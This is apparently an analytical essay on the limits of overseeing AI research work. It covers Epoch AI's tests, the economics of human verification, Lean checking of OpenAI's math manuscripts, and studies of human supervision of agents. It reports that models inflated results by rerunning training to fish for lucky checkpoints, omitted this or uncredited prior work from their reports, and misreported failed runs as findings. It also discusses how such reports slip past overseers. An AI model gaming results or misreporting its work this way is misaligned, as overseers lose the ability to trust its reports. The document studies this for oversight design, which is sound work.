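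Epoch AI graded the results against the standards it uses for its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. Both did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or asked for changes. Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

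*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on tests of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the employee standard, not even the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. This is a reason to doubt any plan that assumes success at gradable tasks will carry over to fuzzy ones.

On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, had trouble identifying the most important findings and relied on their first attempts. More compute makes a second draft possible, but a worker that relies on its first draft won't use the extra compute well. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If a laboratory generated ten reports and had a copy of the worker choose the best, that preference could make the choice worse. A larger panel of copies would probably have the same preference.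 The study covers a small number of tasks at one organisation and uses people's judgement as the standard, so it can't show how large these effects would be in alignment research.

An example from the October round shows what a weak overseer might miss. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If the models would have answered 80 percent of the questions correctly with enough room, and the lost runs were typical, their measured accuracy would be about 62 percent. An overseer that recalculated the result from the logs would get the same number. To find the mistake, the overseer would have to ask why so many runs had no answer.

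### Misleading reports without false statements

A similar problem arose in InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether AI can make a new discovery in machine learning. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared their results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

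On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35 percent of the human technique's improvement. Epoch AI lowered this to 15 percent after allowing for the method's slower training and leaving out gains that didn't come from a real innovation. Fable's method produced no improvement. Although the task had an objective score, interpreting it still took judgement.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would make their methods look better. Fable described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and the records show that both models recognised that this would inflate their results. Fable's final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The reports also gave detailed descriptions of new methods that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably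 seen the human paper in training, got the highest score by building on that paper's technique but never mentioned the paper.

Owen and Bye point out that the first two models' reports weren't directly untrue, so an overseer that checked them sentence by sentence might have approved them. One that also read the models' reasoning and counted their training runs could have found the problem. In this case, extra spending on oversight would help much more if it paid for examining the process than for more readings of the final report.

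### An experiment on shared flaws

More compute is most useful for mistakes that someone could find with enough effort. It can be used to run overseers that read whole research records, repeat experiments under different assumptions and look for every known kind of mistake. Better training is needed to improve workers' judgement about experiments and to make overseers less likely to accept mistakes they would make themselves. Neither more compute nor better training is enough to combine pieces of evidence whose connections are unknown, or to predict whether good judgement on one task will carry over to another. For those problems, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* calls for a better understanding of generalisation and new methods of scalable oversight.

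An experiment could help show where the boundaries are. The paper proposes that one team have an AI hide errors in research papers while another team uses AI to look for them. It also suggests using research questions that scientists answered after the models' training data ended, so the correct answers are available for comparison.

Researchers could combine these ideas by preparing three versions of each collection. One would be sound, one would have a mistake in a single paper, and one would have the same false assumption behind all ten papers. Overseers would use one, ten or a hundred units of compute to estimate the probability that the collection's main conclusion was true. The researchers could repeat the test with copies of the worker, with models from other companies, and with overseers trained on earlier collections. About 100 collections in each condition would usually be enough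 to tell a 40 percent detection rate from a 60 percent one.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so some collections should come from workers trained to win reviewers' approval. To test Carlsmith's plan, the researchers would also develop an evaluation method on empirical topics only, then try it once on forecasts or philosophical arguments with planted flaws.

If overseers caught more shared assumptions when given more compute, a larger oversight budget would answer much of the objection. If they caught more mistakes in individual papers but no more shared assumptions, the laboratory should spend the money on different kinds of evidence or better training. If training helped only in the subjects the overseers had practised on, the laboratory would have little reason to trust their verdict on a safety assessment, however much compute they used.

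## Human checking as the remaining limit

A laboratory can add AI overseers as fast as it can buy chips, but the people who decide whether to trust the results still have limited time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this shortage will limit the whole economy. In their model, AI makes most work cheap, and people's capacity to check it becomes the scarce resource.

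### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

The model compares two costs for each task. In simplified notation, the cost to automate is

c_A = E/(K(A + P))

where E is the complexity of the task, K is compute, A is public knowledge and P is private data that companies hold. The cost to verify is

c_H = wD/S

where w is the checker's pay, D is the delay before anyone learns whether the result was good, and S is the checker's experience. Ten times as much compute cuts the cost to automate to a tenth, but compute doesn't appear in the cost to verify.

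The delay D ranges from milliseconds for an error in a computer program to years for an investment in a new company. The formula counts the whole delay, even if the review takes only an afternoon, because the person who approved the result stays responsible for it until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome, but experts also charge more. If an expert has twice the experience but charges three times as much, the expert's check costs 50 percent more.

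A company automates a task if the cost of doing so, c_A, is less than a person's wage. It can afford to check the result if the cost of a human check, c_H, is less than B, the most it is willing to pay for one. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives four regimes. The shares in the table are invented, because the paper doesn't estimate them.

| Regime | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Share of tasks |
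| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe industrial zone | Yes | Yes | 40% |
| Runaway risk zone | Yes | No | 30% |
| Human artisan zone | No | Yes | 10% |
| Pure tacit zone | No | No | 20% |

The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. Here it is 70 minus 50, or 20 percentage points. This is smaller than the runaway risk zone, which holds 30 percent of tasks, because the gap also subtracts the artisan tasks. If compute became cheap enough for AI to do everything, the safe zone would grow only to 50 percent, and the other half of all work would be automated but unchecked.

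### Why companies may skip the check

Suppose a company earns $100 from a job. Without a check, the job causes $60 of harm on average. A check costs $40 and prevents all of it. Society gains $60 from the job with the check and $40 without it. But if the company pays for only a quarter of the harm, it makes $85 without the check and $60 with it. It will skip the check unless it has to pay for more than two thirds of the harm.

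The total harm also grows with the amount of AI work. Catalini and colleagues write it as

(1 − a)(1 − v)L

where L is the amount of AI labour, v is the share that people can verify, and a is how well the AI's aims match people's intentions. If a company verifies half of its AI work and then runs ten times as many agents, it has to verify 95 percent to keep the harm from growing. The formula treats verified work as harmless, which is generous to the checkers.

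The paper's main remedy is to make companies liable for harm or require them to insure against it, which would raise the budget B. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini argues that rules restricting AI to assisting human workers probably wouldn't survive competition.

Catalini and colleagues also expect people to become worse at checking. Experts learned their trade by doing routine work, which companies now give to AI. In the paper's simplest version, experience eventually settles at

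S = (T + R)/d

where T is time spent on routine work, R is time spent on deliberate practice, and d is the rate at which skills fade. If routine work falls from 50 to 10 percent of people's time and nothing replaces it, experience falls by 80 percent and each check costs five times as much. The paper calls this the *missing junior loop*. It also describes a *codifier's curse*, in which experts' corrections become training data that helps AI take over their work.

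As evidence, the paper cites a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This shows that fewer people are getting early experience, but not yet that the ability to check work has declined. Such a decline would also be slow. If skills fade at 10 percent a year, half of the decline takes about seven years. An AI laboratory is likely to run short of checkers much sooner because its agents produce more work to check.

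### When AI overseers do the checking

Catalini and colleagues also consider AI verification, which makes the cost of a check the lower of wD/S and x/K, where x is the computation a check needs. As compute grows, AI becomes the cheaper checker for almost everything. They regard this as a trap because of correlated errors. They multiply the rate at which AI drifts from people's intentions by a penalty "much greater than 1", but give no measurement to support that size.

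The experiments with panels of AI judges showed that such errors occur, but their size depends on the overseers and the task. The formula for AI verification also leaves out the delay D. Taken literally, it implies that enough compute could remove nearly all the burden of checking a ten-year forecast. Overseers can shorten the reading, but they still have to wait when only later events can show whether a result is right.

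The claim that verification depends on human time is partly a matter of definition. If a machine can perform a check, as with a software test, the paper counts the check as part of doing the task, and only the remaining checks count as human verification. Human verification can therefore stay the bottleneck in the model even as less work needs it.

People still have to find out how reliable the AI overseers are. Suppose a person spends 30 minutes on each of 400 overseer verdicts, or 200 hours in all. If the overseers then check a million results, that is less than a second of human time per result. The laboratory would have to repeat this for every new version of the overseer and every kind of work, so the total could be large, but it wouldn't grow with the number of copies. With six versions a year and 20 kinds of work, it would take 24,000 hours a year, or about 12 full-time people.

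Having a person check a sample of the overseers' verdicts saves human time only if that person can tell when an overseer is wrong, which is hard on fuzzy tasks. Sampling is also too weak to rule out rare disasters, since a perfect score on 400 verdicts is consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.7 percent. If another layer of AI checks the overseers, that layer needs checking too. At some point, the laboratory needs evidence other than a model's opinion, such as an experiment with a known answer.

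### How many results people can accept

Some results may be too important for a laboratory to accept on an AI's word. If people must spend t hours on each result and have H hours available, then

accepted results ≤ H/t

however many copies are running. A thousand results a day at 30 minutes each need 500 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour days. If the laboratory has only 100 hours, it can accept at most 200 results a day, and doubling the number of workers just makes the queue longer.

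Oversight compute can still bring the laboratory closer to the limit by removing bad results before people see them. If 40 percent of results are sound, people who read 200 will accept 80. If AI overseers first remove three quarters of the unsound results without rejecting any sound ones, 73 percent of what remains is sound, and people will accept about 145. Overseers can also raise the limit by reducing t, the time a person needs to check a result. An overseer might rerun the experiment and point to the two assumptions a person needs to judge. If that cuts the time from 30 minutes to six, people can check all thousand results in the same 100 hours.

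The formula gives the maximum number of results people can check, but a laboratory under pressure may accept the rest unchecked or have people skim everything. Suppose 100 of the thousand results are bad, a 30-minute reading catches 80 percent of bad results, and a six-minute reading catches 30 percent. Reading 200 results carefully and discarding the rest yields 184 accepted results, of which 2.2 percent are bad. Skimming all thousand yields 970, of which 7.2 percent are bad. Skimming looks far more productive, especially to a manager who counts only accepted results.

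### What a sample can show

Reading a random 5 percent of a thousand results takes 25 hours instead of 500. This is a good way to detect widespread errors. If 100 of the thousand results are bad, a sample of 50 has a better than 99 percent chance of including at least one. If only ten are bad, that chance falls to 40 percent.

If people read 50 of a day's 1,000 results and find no bad ones, the full thousand could still include as many as 56 bad results, at 95 percent confidence. After 20 such days, they have read 1,000 results, and the upper limit on the error rate falls to about 0.3 percent, provided that the work hasn't changed in the meantime.

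Checking a sample of results doesn't show whether any particular result outside it is correct. If people read a random 50 of a thousand results, and one of the thousand would cause a disaster, there is a 95 percent chance that nobody reads it. Sampling over more days doesn't help, because the first such result to go unread causes the disaster. Sampling also measures only the errors that readers recognise.

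Random sampling also ignores how results depend on each other. If a hundred later studies build on one result, a mistake in it does much more damage than a mistake in a study that nobody uses. A laboratory should therefore check every result that many others depend on, and sample the rest.

### Checking 722 mathematics papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models worked an average of three hours on each result. If an expert needed 20 hours to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take more than 14,000 hours, or about seven years of one person's work.

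OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, partly to repair proofs and correct statements, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The withdrawal rate is low, but it reflects only the errors that someone found within a day.

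About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Every step has to follow from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems, and a program called the kernel accepts or rejects the whole proof. Its decision doesn't depend on how persuasive the author is or whether the author and reader share blind spots. If a sign error breaks the argument, the kernel rejects the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code.

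This kind of checking is becoming routine for human work too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers. The kernel is also software and, according to Xena, has had a bug that could let a false proof through. But after such a bug is fixed, a computer can recheck the old proofs without taking any of the experts' time.

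### What the proof checker leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but someone still has to check that this is the statement people care about. Suppose a file is meant to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number. The theorem is then trivial, because every even number greater than 2 is 1 plus another odd number, and Lean will correctly accept the proof.

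Mismatches also occur in practice. In a Mastodon post, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's finding that of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean file is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean hasn't checked the claimed proof of the conjecture. OpenAI hadn't said that the code covered the main results, so this isn't evidence of cheating. But anyone who took the presence of Lean code to mean that Lean had checked the main result would have been wrong for about 13 percent of the theorems. Xena recommends a series of tests for AI-written Lean code, which nobody had yet run systematically on OpenAI's release.

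Even so, people save a lot of time. If reading a formal statement and its definitions takes 30 minutes and checking the proof would take 20 hours, people can vouch for 40 times as many theorems in the same time. The 290 theorems would take 145 hours instead of 5,800. Definitions from Lean's shared library, Mathlib, reduce the work further because many people already rely on them.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof about *blow-up* in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In blow-up, a solution that starts out smooth breaks down after a finite time. They found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but anyone who reads the written proof is learning an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

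Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text into Lean without changing its meaning. This problem is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve in general. The proof covers all possible texts, including very ambiguous ones, so it doesn't show how often AI mistranslates an ordinary paper. A laboratory would need that rate to decide how much human checking to keep.

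People may also want to understand a theorem, and Lean can't do that for them. In the Proofs and Prompts essay, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman would claim to *know* a result is true only after studying the proof. An AI worker can still build on a theorem that no person understands, but people choosing the next research question may need to know why the theorem is true.

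Some Lean experts worry about moving too fast. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to translate mathematics into Lean, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A laboratory faces a similar danger if thousands of later proofs use a library of definitions that nobody read carefully.

### A conference with twice as many papers

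Reviewers of new research already face the H/t limit. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. If each paper takes 24 hours to review, the total rises from about 19,200 hours to about 40,000. That is about 400 hours for each of the 99 programme committee members, though outside reviewers do part of the work.

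STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the rules changed because AI lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. The conference had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without new limits. Each author can now submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors and reviewers to use AI but holds people responsible for the papers, reviews and decisions.

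Authors also have to record a 20-to-30-minute talk that shows they understand the work themselves. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Producing another paper with AI may take an author very little time, but learning to explain it still takes hours. The video therefore moves some of the human work from reviewers to authors, who have a reason to submit fewer papers if each one takes them a week of study.

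The quality of a talk doesn't show whether the proof is correct. A conference can accept this limitation because one of its purposes is to let researchers learn from each other. A laboratory that only needs correct results would do better to spend reviewers' time on the formal statements.

### How people supervise agents

The calculations so far assume that people use their hours well. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers about how they oversee AI agents. Sixteen used agents for work several times a week, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

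The developers oversaw the agent by setting limits before it started, planning the work with it, watching it run, and reviewing its output. Setting limits and planning take human time but can prevent errors that would be hard to find later, so a laboratory that counts only review time will underestimate how much human time its agents require.

The developers interviewed found agent-written code hard to review, and aimed for oversight that was efficient rather than perfect. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This reduces t to almost nothing, but it is only as reliable as the tests, and Anthropic's automated researchers found many ways to score well without doing what the human researchers wanted. The interviews show that experienced people take such shortcuts, but not how many errors get through as a result. The sample was also only 17 keen users, mostly from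 one company, so it can't represent developers in general.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI agents makes people worse at it. The paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment. People who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention, which the paper calls *approval fatigue*. They also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they lose skills they no longer practise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

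Much of this evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from people using chatbots, so the size of the effect for agents is uncertain. But if a laboratory's AI overseers remove nearly all the bad results, the people who check after them will see almost only good ones and may stop looking. Planting violations among the results would help keep them attentive.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue, giving them work that maintains their skills, and designing software that makes them stop and think at important moments. All of these take human hours. If people can review carefully for only four hours of an eight-hour day, the laboratory with a thousand results to read needs 125 reviewers instead of 63.
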